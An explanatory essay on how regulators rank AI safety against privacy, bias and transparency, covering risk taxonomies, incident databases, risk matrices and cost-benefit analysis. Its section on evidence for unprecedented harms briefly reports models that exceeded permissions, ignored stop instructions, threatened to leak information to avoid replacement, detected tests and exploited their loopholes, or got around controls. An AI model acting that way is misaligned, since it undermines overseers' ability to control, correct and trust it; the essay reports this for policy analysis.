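# How Regulators Rank AI Safety Against Privacy, Bias, Transparency and Other AI Risks

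## Why regulators have to rank AI risks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that produce predictions, recommendations, decisions, text or images with fairly little human involvement. Companies and governments use them to screen job applicants, diagnose disease and steer cars, and the most capable can write software and carry out long tasks on their own. Preventing harm from these systems is largely the job of regulators, public bodies with the legal power to set rules, check whether people follow them and penalise those who do not. *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) lists several regulators for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI: the European Commission's AI Office, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the authorities that each member state names.

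No regulator can pursue every risk at once. An agency has a fixed budget, few people who understand the technology, and only the powers its statute gives it. A parliament has time for a few technology bills in a session. Priority-setting means deciding which risks get law, money, staff and enforcement first, and it happens even if nobody writes the ranking down. For example, an agency that answers complaints in the order they arrive ranks the harms people notice above the ones they don't, such as when a job applicant never learns that a program rejected her.

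A priority can take the form of a legal duty, such as a requirement that companies test a product before they sell it. Such a duty is slow to create and hard to undo. A priority can also be a budget line, which can disappear the next year. Hiring matters too, because an agency that employs a specialist in pathogens but no discrimination lawyer has limited which cases it will understand. An agency's remit, the list of subjects on which it may act, matters even more. A data protection authority can fine a company for misusing personal records but generally has no power over a chatbot that explains how to culture a virus. Agencies also set priorities when they choose which of several hundred open cases get an investigator this year. Sometimes a government creates a new body. According to a minister's statement to the UK Parliament, Britain launched the world's first AI Safety Institute in 2023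 to build the state's own capacity for safety testing and research.

### Safety, privacy, bias and transparency

In the narrow sense, AI safety means preventing severe, large-scale harm from capable AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. A model that gave a terrorist workable help with a biological weapon would be a safety failure. Many officials use the term more broadly. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the meeting it was about to host, acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and defined it as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms to individuals. Under that definition, safety includes bias, such as discrimination by a hiring program, so regulators cannot rank one against the other.

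Privacy is a person's control over information about herself. Cameras that use AI to profile people in public places threaten it, and a bill introduced in Washington State in 2021 would have barred public agencies from installing such equipment in certain places. Bias means that a system systematically treats some groups of people worse or works less well for them. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski describes the best-known case in *The Developing Law of AI* (2023). Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that face-recognition programs trained on white male faces were notably bad at identifying black women. Transparency means that users, regulators or the public can learn how a system was built, how it behaves and why it reached a decision. An applicant lacks it if a program turns her down and she cannot find out why.

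Transparency is hard to rank against the other risks because people value it partly for its own sake and regulators also need it to find the other harms. An applicant is owed a reason for a decision even if the decision was right. An auditor who cannot see a hiring program's results for men and women separately will not discover that it is biased, and a government that cannot learn how a laboratory's model behaved in tests cannot judge how dangerous the model is. A regulator that ranks transparency last, and funds it accordingly, will therefore know less about the risks it ranked higher. Both roles appear in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where governments listed transparency beside privacy and bias as an issue that needed attention and also asked the developers of powerful models to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities.

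Ranking also needs a few terms from safety engineering. A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Likelihood is the chance that it will do so over some period, severity is how bad the harm would be, and risk combines the two. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* sets out the mathematical definition of risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the measurable harm it would cause. That product is usually called expected loss.

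People can agree on how severe a harm would be and still disagree about how likely it is, as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows. An elastic seal in a booster rocket failed after a freezing night. Nobody could dispute the severity, because the shuttle had no escape system and losing it meant losing its crew of seven. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) recounts that NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put it at about 1 in 100 launches when the physicist Richard Feynman asked them. With seven people aboard, the managers' figure gives 0.00007 expected deaths per launch and the engineers' figure gives 0.07, a thousand times as many. With AI, people also dispute the severity, and for a harm like loss of privacy they do not even agree on the unit to measure it in.

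### Risk-based regulation

The usual response to scarce resources is risk-based regulation, which concentrates duties where lawmakers or officials think the risk is highest and imposes few on everyone else. European legislators built the AI Act this way. Kaminski finds at least four traditions behind the idea. One developed in American agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s and is heavily quantitative. A second, from American environmental law, treats risk assessment as a form of democratic oversight. A third is the continuous cycle companies use to find and manage risks internally, which the voluntary AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows. The fourth, which Kaminski calls the "UK version", is the closest to priority-setting because the state allocates its regulatory capacity and enforcement according to the risks posed.

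Regulating AI risks in advance is attractive because AI harms resemble pollution, as Kaminski points out. They spread across many people, are hard to trace to a culprit, and in some cases have not happened yet. Someone who suspects she was refused a loan because of an algorithm will struggle to prove it in court, but an expert agency can examine the whole system beforehand.

She objects that the method handles harms to individual rights poorly, partly because they are hard to measure. Officials can measure the concentration of a toxic chemical and set a limit, but an instruction to make an AI system fair comes with no such limit. Nor can they count the loss of dignity or autonomy that comes with being watched the way they count victims of identity theft, and harms that nobody can count tend to be left out of the calculation. Risk analysis also weighs effects across whole populations, so a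 modest benefit to many people can outweigh a grave injury to a few, even though a right is supposed to protect each person who holds it. Analysts have often used an average person as their standard, in practice an adult white man, which is a poor starting point for assessing bias because bias by definition affects some groups and not others.

Kaminski's third complaint is that numbers can hide political choices, which matters for any attempt to rank risks by formula. When American regulators had to decide how much of a carcinogen to allow in food, they had only animal studies, so they converted the results to humans with a factor of one hundred. The factor looked scientific, but it was a judgement about how cautious to be, and few people outside the agencies could notice this.

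The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act partly supports her reading. It would have required independent bodies to inspect high-risk AI systems that raised questions of physical safety, while companies supplying systems that mainly affected fundamental rights would check their own. But she argues by analogy from environmental, food and drug law, and in 2023 there was little enforcement of AI rules to test her argument against. She grants that risk regulation may be "a good-enough fit" for AI in many ways. She also notes that the EU's data protection law pairs risk assessment with rights that individuals can invoke, which suggests that the problem is using risk regulation alone.

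Catastrophes are also hard to quantify, which weakens the idea that the method simply favours safety over rights. Complex systems produce many tiny failures and a few enormous ones, and nobody can say in advance what the enormous ones will be. In an example that Kaminski takes from the legal scholar Daniel Farber, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not put a number on them. A regulator that works only with measurable risks will do well on car crashes and wrong doses of medicine, but it will tend to neglect harms to a person's dignity and unprecedented disasters.

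### The dispute of 2023

The question of which AI risks should come first reached the general public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had signed it, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* also acknowledged a broad spectrum of urgent risks, and in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate ones.

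Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They wrote that existing systems were already doing concentrated harm, and that people misusing AI would become dangerous well before any AI acting on its own. They also distrusted the industry leaders who had signed, because those leaders stood to gain from the rules they were proposing. Their argument rested partly on the belief that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. That was a fair reading in May 2023, but it is now more out of date than the rest of their argument.

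About a month later, the journal *Nature* took the same side in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encouraged nations to race to build it, which benefited technology firms, and that it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Price and Connelly objected that the critics were absurdly assuming that people cannot worry about two things at once. Their objection seems right about public debate, but it is less useful to a regulator, because an investigator who spends the year on one kind of case is not available for the other.

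In November the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It had ranked the risks beforehand and decided that the summit would concentrate on misuse, such as biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The government said that bias, misinformation and mass automation were serious, but that other international bodies and each country's domestic policy could deal with them better. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and human rights groups, signed the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, then prime minister, in protest. They called the summit a missed opportunity that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign, added that public bodies in Britain were already exposing people to automated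 error and bias on a massive scale.

On the summit's opening day, the UK government (2023) announced that twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Its diplomatic wording implies an order of priority. The signatories called privacy, bias, transparency and several other issues "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them. They called understanding the risks of the most capable models "especially urgent", and the agenda at the end of the text covers only those risks. Some participants disagreed with this emphasis. According to the UK government's (2023) summaries, one round table used the language of those more concerned about the most capable models, describing the societal risks of known AI systems as "an existential threat to democracy".

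The British agenda was partly a division of labour, because it left some risks to other forums rather than ignoring them. The programme of a two-day meeting doesn't show whether those forums had the staff and powers to do their share.

### The summits after Bletchley

Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and in *From New Delhi to Geneva* the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider wants the next host to build on them. The word "safety" was later dropped from the title. The New Delhi meeting of February 2026 was called the AI Impact Summit, and Switzerland announced there that it would host in 2027, according to digitalswitzerland (2026), an umbrella organisation for digital policy. The United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

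Switzerland has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme of its summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). BAKOM's official page, *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety appears there only as one of three adjectives, and in its broad sense. Titles and themes are weak evidence of how governments spend their money, but they show what a host thinks will persuade other governments to take part, which by 2026 was economic opportunity.

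Human rights also remained a concern. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for some forty countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he asked for AI firmly anchored in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. Two months later the debate over catastrophic risk was back in the news. Chee and colleagues reported that the debate about slowing AI down had intensified after revelations that rogue models had hacked servers and the resignations of safety researchers from leading laboratories. American lawmakers were by then discussing whether to require a "kill switch".

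## Listing the risks and gathering evidence on each

A government needs a list of AI risks before it can rank them. One of the largest is the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several other institutions maintain. It holds 1,725 risks from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI risk repository* that they built it because researchers, policymakers and companies define and name AI risks inconsistently.

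The team described its method in a preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). They searched academic databases, asked the people who wrote the documents they found to suggest others, and checked which works those documents cited and which cited them. They recorded each risk as its source described it, took the existing classification that fitted best, and revised it whenever a risk did not fit. They ended up with two classifications, because some sources sort risks by cause and others by the kind of harm. The causal one sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether this is on purpose, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use.

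The classification by harm has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the 24 subdomains within them. Two cover bias, one for unfair discrimination and one for systems that work less well for some groups. Privacy shares a domain with security flaws, while surveillance, weapons and mass harm come under malicious actors. The seventh domain includes AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, dangerous capabilities, ordinary unreliability, the welfare of AI systems and lack of transparency. A ranking of the seven domains would therefore put transparency and loss of control in the same place, even if a regulator wanted to rank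 them far apart.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* takes its categories from existing policies instead of research. The team read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers, line by line. They organized 314 risk categories into four levels. The top level consists of system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. The list is useful to regulators because it shows which harms governments or companies have already tried to forbid. However, the team left out the policies that companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, for example because it could help with biological weapons. They wanted prohibitions on users, which are easier to compare with law. Counting the categories would therefore underestimate how much companies worry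 about catastrophe. The list also includes things that governments forbid to protect themselves, such as "subverting state power" in China, where the researchers say enforcement amounts to censorship.

### How the categories change the ranking

Suppose 100 officials each name the AI risk they would deal with first. The table shows their invented votes under three versions of the list. The second version merges three safety risks into one, and the third splits bias into three.

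| Rank | Original list | Safety risks merged | Bias split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bias, 34 | Safety, 39 | Privacy, 27 |
| 2 | Privacy, 27 | Bias, 34 | Weapons, 15 |
| 3 | Weapons, 15 | Privacy, 27 | Discriminatory decisions, 14 |
| 4 | Cyberattacks, 13 | | Cyberattacks, 13 |
| 5 | Loss of control, 11 | | Demeaning content, 12 |
| 6 | | | Loss of control, 11 |
| 7 | | | Unequal performance, 8 |

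The officials hold the same views in every column, but the top-ranked risk changes. Bias ranks first on the original list, but when it is split into narrower risks, none of them ranks higher than third. Having officials score every risk instead of choosing one would prevent this vote splitting, although a risk divided into many parts could still take several places in a top ten.

Splitting has the opposite effect when someone ranks risks by their number of entries in a database. In the MIT preprint, exposure to toxic content made up 8 per cent of all listed risks and loss of privacy 5 per cent, even though 59 per cent of the source documents mentioned privacy and only 33 per cent mentioned toxic content. The most likely explanation is that the documents on toxic content list many varieties of it. The total number of entries is also a poor measure of danger. The repository grew from about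 770 risks in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025 because the team added 31 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

### What counts as safety

Safety is the widest category, and researchers disagree about what belongs in it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems counts as AI safety. By that definition, the field includes bias, privacy and misinformation as much as weapons. The paper rejects a narrower usage, common among safety researchers, that reserves the term for catastrophic harm from future systems.

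Part of their case is technical. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, and many safety techniques apply to both. They also argue that an institution that reserves "safety" for catastrophes gives other harms lower priority before anyone has compared them, and leaves the people who study those harms out of political discussions. They add that companies can advertise their safety work while resisting effective rules.

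Some people worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention under the broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still be funded wherever it reduced harm the most, though they suspect it would not rank first. They assume that funders can compare an audit for discrimination with research on losing control of AI. But they also point out that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess, so a cautious funder may favour it regardless of merit.

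The narrow definition at least makes it possible to rank safety against bias, and the two research communities can work together without merging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, favour joint work on shared problems such as transparency, but they accept that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute. They used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from AI safety and from AI ethics, the field that studies bias and other social harms. They found that 95.4 per cent did not engage with the tension between the two fields and only 32 papers were openly confrontational. The lack of engagement probably reflects specialisation more than hostility, because a paper about measuring fairness in lending has little reason to mention loss of control.

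*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review, covered 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, an ordinary reliability problem, which counts against the idea that safety research has only ever been about extinction. But the sample leans towards engineering, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words such as "robust" and left out most preprints and the online forums where people discuss catastrophic risk. They also warn that if people associate safety with predictions of extinction, those who doubt the predictions may turn against safety measures in general.

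The definition of AI safety affects who is consulted and what gets funded. A safety institute with a narrow remit will consult specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and machine learning, and some other body must pay for work on discrimination. Under a broad remit, privacy researchers and discrimination lawyers can also ask to be consulted and compete for the same grants. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broad remit. They ask funders to support research that makes no mention of catastrophe, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. But a government with a broad remit could spend its whole safety budget on one kind of harm and still claim to cover them all. Requiring it to publish its spending by type of harm would make this harder.

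### What incident databases record

Once a regulator has listed the risks, it needs to know which ones are causing harm. Much of the evidence comes from public incident databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems. Volunteers submit news articles, legal filings and other documents, and human editors review them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which gathers news reports automatically and uses language models to sort them. AIM classes an event as an incident if AI led to harm and as a hazard if AI plausibly could have. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AIID in spring 2026, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM.

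The yearly counts of AI incidents and hazards are rising fast. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, puts the OECD monitor's combined total of incidents and hazards at about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and over 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of roughly 6,900 a year. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AIID rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024.

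These counts depend on how much people use AI, how often its use does harm, and what share of the harm gets reported. A regulator needs to separate these factors because the same count can call for different responses. Between 2024 and 2025 the OECD total grew by a factor of about 1.7. Assuming the share of harm reported stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 15 per cent if AI use doubled, but rose by over 40 per cent if use grew by only a fifth.

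Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose narrower questions, of the form "among these people, exposed in this way, how many suffer this harm per year?" An analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares the trends. If exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, the risk is escalating and needs urgent attention. If exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls, existing safeguards may be working. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate where the plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100.

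Their test case shows why this caution is necessary. They asked how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when people sought support. The AIID contained two matching records for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 it contained twelve, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Nearly all of those instances must come from a few composite records, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of records rose sixfold and the number of recorded instances rose at least five-thousandfold, but neither increase measures how much more dangerous chatbots became.

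Databases can also count the same event twice. The OECD monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so it may count a lawsuit filed a month after an accident as a new incident. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three databases, removed the OECD's records of events without actual harm and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed that spring.

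### The harms that stay out of the record

A harm must pass six steps to enter a database, a process Mengesha and colleagues describe as a funnel. Somebody must detect the harm and recognise that AI was responsible. A record must exist and reach a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. Differences in the chance of passing each step compound. As an invented example, suppose a conspicuous harm has a 90 per cent chance of passing each step and an obscure one has a 50 per cent chance. About 53 per cent of the conspicuous harms would enter the database, but only 1.6 per cent of the obscure ones. If the two were equally common, the database would contain about 34 conspicuous cases for every obscure one.

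A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is easy to document because there is a body, a police report and news coverage. Discrimination is often hard to detect in the first place, because a rejected job applicant sees only her own result. The employer or the software company may have everyone's results, but neither has much reason to publish them. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where English is not the main language. No single borrower can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

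Slow harms are also hard to see. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, lists dependency and subtle persuasion among the harms that rarely produce an event to report. News coverage also skews the count. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, public attention pushes up the numbers in the AI Incident Database (AIID), while journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. These biases work in opposite directions, so nobody can correct the count with a single multiplier.

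The risks that experts list can differ greatly from the incidents that databases contain. In the MIT preprint, more documents covered socioeconomic and environmental harm than any other domain, at 76 per cent. Yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts AIID incidents into the same seven domains, shows no more than three incidents of this kind in any year from 2015 to 2025. Concentration of wealth and worsening jobs are hard to record as incidents because they do not happen on a particular day to a particular person. *How is AI harming us?* also acknowledges that reporting is voluntary and that the trends are only indicative. In a pilot with ten incidents, the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found only "fair" agreement between two expert reviewers on how severe the harm was.

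Companies know more about incidents than journalists do but seldom disclose what they know. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risk disclosures that companies must file with the US securities regulator. For 1,901 incidents they had filings from both before and after the event, and in half of these cases the company had never disclosed that type of risk. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes. Companies had themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. This is unsurprising, because American law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, but it means that a regulator cannot use the filings to fill the gaps in journalists' reporting. The undisclosed share fell from half to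 42 per cent when Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents by seven broad domains of risk instead of 24 subdomains.

A low incident count is therefore weak evidence that a harm is rare, and almost no evidence in the case of discrimination. To find out how common a harm is, a regulator has to demand results broken down by group or send in auditors. Such checks can also change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an independent audit after which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates.

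### Evidence on harms without precedent

Incident counts are also useless for assessing the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. The main substitute is testing, in which evaluators give a model a dangerous task in a controlled setting, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and see how far it gets. The World Internet Conference report describes models that carried out multi-step attacks on their own in such networks, and others that exceeded their permissions or did not stop when told to. In simulated companies, some models threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced.

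A test of this kind shows what a model can do under test conditions. The simulated networks had no active defenders and the companies were fictional, so the results do not translate directly into a probability of harm. Tests can also understate the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, found that models had increasingly learned to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Sometimes the results are inconclusive. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

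Near misses are another source of evidence. Aviation investigators study flights that almost collided because near misses are far more common than collisions and have many of the same causes. The OECD's "hazards" category and the AIID's "near harms" category apply this idea to AI. But aviation investigators can judge which near misses matter by comparing them with past crashes, and there has been no AI catastrophe to use for such a comparison. Few governments collect reports of AI near misses. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference report assessed, fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

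In the summer of 2026, models being evaluated affected real systems outside the tests, according to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. According to the World Internet Conference report, OpenAI's model got around the controls on it, while Anthropic's models reached outside systems because people had misconfigured the test environments. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, but the incidents weaken the objection that alarming behaviour in tests is an artefact of the laboratory, because the effects reached beyond it. They provide less evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. They also suggest inspecting a test environment before putting a capable model inside it, a precaution that takes fairly little effort.

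Forecasts are the remaining option. Bengio and colleagues used OECD scenarios and work by the Forecasting Research Institute to conclude that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Forecasts about next year's models are useful partly because people can check them and learn whose judgement to trust, whereas experts' estimates of the probability of extinction have no track record to check.

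### How much proof to demand

Advocates of evidence-based AI policy have good reasons for wanting governments to regulate where research has shown both a risk and a remedy that works. Rules cost money, and large companies can bear the expense more easily than small ones. A law written for an imagined danger may stay in force long after people have stopped believing in the danger. Without a standard of proof, a regulator could also end up following whoever makes the most frightening claims.

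Critics reply that demanding proof of harm favours the risks that have already happened. Fraud meets the standard easily because it leaves victims and bank records. A pandemic started with the help of AI could meet it only after the deaths that the policy was supposed to prevent. The standard also works against present harms that victims cannot see, because it favours whatever is easy to document. It can also reward secrecy, because harm is harder to prove when a company refuses access to its systems.

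Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is most serious for measures that are expensive and hard to reverse. It is much less serious for rules meant to produce evidence, such as duties to test models, report incidents or give auditors access. A government can justify these rules on a reasonable suspicion and require stronger evidence before it bans a product. California took a step in this direction with a 2025 law that requires a few frontier developers to report catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. However, Mengesha and colleagues note that the law does not require anyone to make the reports public and does not cover the ordinary systems that screen tenants or job applicants.

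### What the International AI Safety Report covers

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley summit so that they would have a common body of evidence. The second edition appeared in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, but the independent writers had full control of the content. The report makes no policy recommendations.

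The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" from general-purpose AI, which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They sort these into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control, and the systemic risks are effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The scope extends beyond catastrophic risks, and some of the harms, such as scams and sexual images made without consent, are already well documented. But the new edition drops bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered.

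Bengio, who chairs the report, gives two reasons for its limited scope. Careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and a narrower report can complement other efforts, above all the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. These are sensible reasons to divide up scientific work, but the risks don't separate neatly. The newest models can also discriminate or leak personal data, and changes in their capabilities may change those risks too. The hosts at Bletchley similarly left bias to other forums. This arrangement will work if governments also read the other assessments, but a minister who took the 2026 report for a complete list of AI risks would leave privacy and bias out of the ranking.

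## Putting different kinds of harm on one scale

A regulator with evidence on every risk still has to compare an unfair job rejection with a leaked medical file and mass deaths. Suppose it faces three hypothetical risks next year. Biased hiring software is certain to do $1 billion of harm, mostly in lost wages. A leak of personal data from a chatbot has a 50 per cent chance of happening and would also do $1 billion of harm. A catastrophe that AI helps to cause has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening and would do $10 trillion of harm. Multiplying each probability by the loss gives expected losses of $1 billion for biased hiring, $0.5 billion for the leak and $10 billion for the catastrophe. The catastrophe ranks first by this measure, but some common methods rank it last.

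### Likelihood times impact

Professional risk managers usually start with expected loss, which is the impact of a risk weighted by its likelihood. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by this measure and then divide their effort in proportion to it. In the example, the catastrophe would get about 87 per cent of the effort, biased hiring 9 per cent and the leak 4 per cent.

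NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is looser. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) outlines its four steps: an organisation sets up a system for managing risk, identifies risks in context, assesses them, then prioritises and deals with them. Saeri and colleagues add that NIST expects organisations to triage.

Multiplying likelihood by impact is useful because anyone who disagrees with the result can see which number to dispute. But nobody has reliable numbers for most AI risks, so many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, each usually scored from 1 to 5. A committee places each risk in a cell and multiplies the two scores, and it can get through thirty risks in an afternoon.

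Multiplying impact scores by likelihood scores can misrank the three invented risks. Suppose a harm of $100 million to $10 billion scores 4 for impact and anything larger scores 5, while certainty scores 5 for likelihood, an even chance 3 and a 0.1 per cent chance 1. Biased hiring then gets 20 points, the leak 12 and the catastrophe 5. The catastrophe has ten times the expected loss of biased hiring but a quarter of its score, because a loss 10,000 times as large adds only one point for impact, while a probability one-thousandth as large removes four points for likelihood.

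The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published the best-known criticism of risk matrices in 2008. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. His most damaging result, explained on the blog Eight to Late (2009), is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", or less accurate than ranking the risks at random, when the more likely harms are also the smaller ones.

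A four-cell grid shows why. In this example, a probability above 50 per cent counts as high, as does a loss above $500 million. A hazard is rated "low" if neither is high and "medium" if only one is. A 40 per cent chance of losing $400 million is therefore "low", with an expected loss of $160 million. A 10 per cent chance of losing $700 million and a 70 per cent chance of losing $100 million are both "medium", but each has an expected loss of only $70 million. In all three cases, the probability, written as a fraction, and the loss in billions of dollars add up to 0.8. Among hazards with that sum, every "medium" one has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one.

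Eight to Late notes that such mixtures of likely small harms and unlikely large ones are common. AI risks are a clear example, since privacy violations happen daily and an AI catastrophe has never happened. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox of the same mistake in a real standard, in which the categories of an American military safety standard put two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

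Cox's minimum requirement for a matrix was that every risk in its top category be larger than every risk in its bottom category. The five-point matrix above fails this test if 20 points counts as red and 5 as green. One repair is to score both loss and probability by factors of ten, one point for each, and add the points instead of multiplying them. A loss of $1 billion then gets 9 points and a loss of $10 trillion gets 13. Certainty subtracts nothing, an even chance subtracts 0.3 and a chance of one in a thousand subtracts 3. The catastrophe scores 10, biased hiring 9 and the leak 8.7, which matches the order of their expected losses. This method still needs a rough probability for the catastrophe, and an estimate ten times too low would give it the same score as biased hiring.

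### Putting a price on harm

Cost-benefit analysis is meant to show a regulator where its money would do the most good, which a ranking of risks by size cannot do. An analyst estimates how much harm a proposed rule would prevent, converts that into money, subtracts the costs of complying with the rule and enforcing it, and does the same for the alternatives.

Suppose $50 million spent on auditing hiring software would prevent 40 per cent of the biased hiring, a benefit of $400 million. To match this, the same sum spent on preventing the catastrophe would have to cut its probability from 0.1 to 0.096 per cent. If officials think a safety programme would achieve less than that, they should pay for the audits first, even though the expected harm from the catastrophe is ten times as large. If they think it would cut the probability to 0.09 per cent, a benefit of $1 billion, they should pay for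 the safety programme. Dividing effort in proportion to expected harm, as ISO 31000 advises, ignores how much of each harm the money would prevent.

To include deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they calculate from what people accept or pay for small changes in their own risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions choices of job and of consumer products as decisions in which people weigh such risks. If 100,000 workers each want an extra $142 a year to accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of being killed, they can expect one death among them and receive $14.2 million in total, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million. The web page for the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this as the current figure, for analyses with a base year of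 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has raised it since then in line with prices and real incomes.

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life* recommends using the Transportation Department's value for a statistical life in the department's own rules. A life saved at a border crossing then counts as much as a life saved on a motorway, and neither department can raise its programmes' ranking by quietly choosing a higher value. AI regulators have no shared value for a leaked medical record or a discriminatory rejection. An analyst can add up the wages that rejected applicants lost, say $20,000 each for 50,000 people, and arrive at the $1 billion in the example, but that total leaves out the humiliation and the people who stopped applying.

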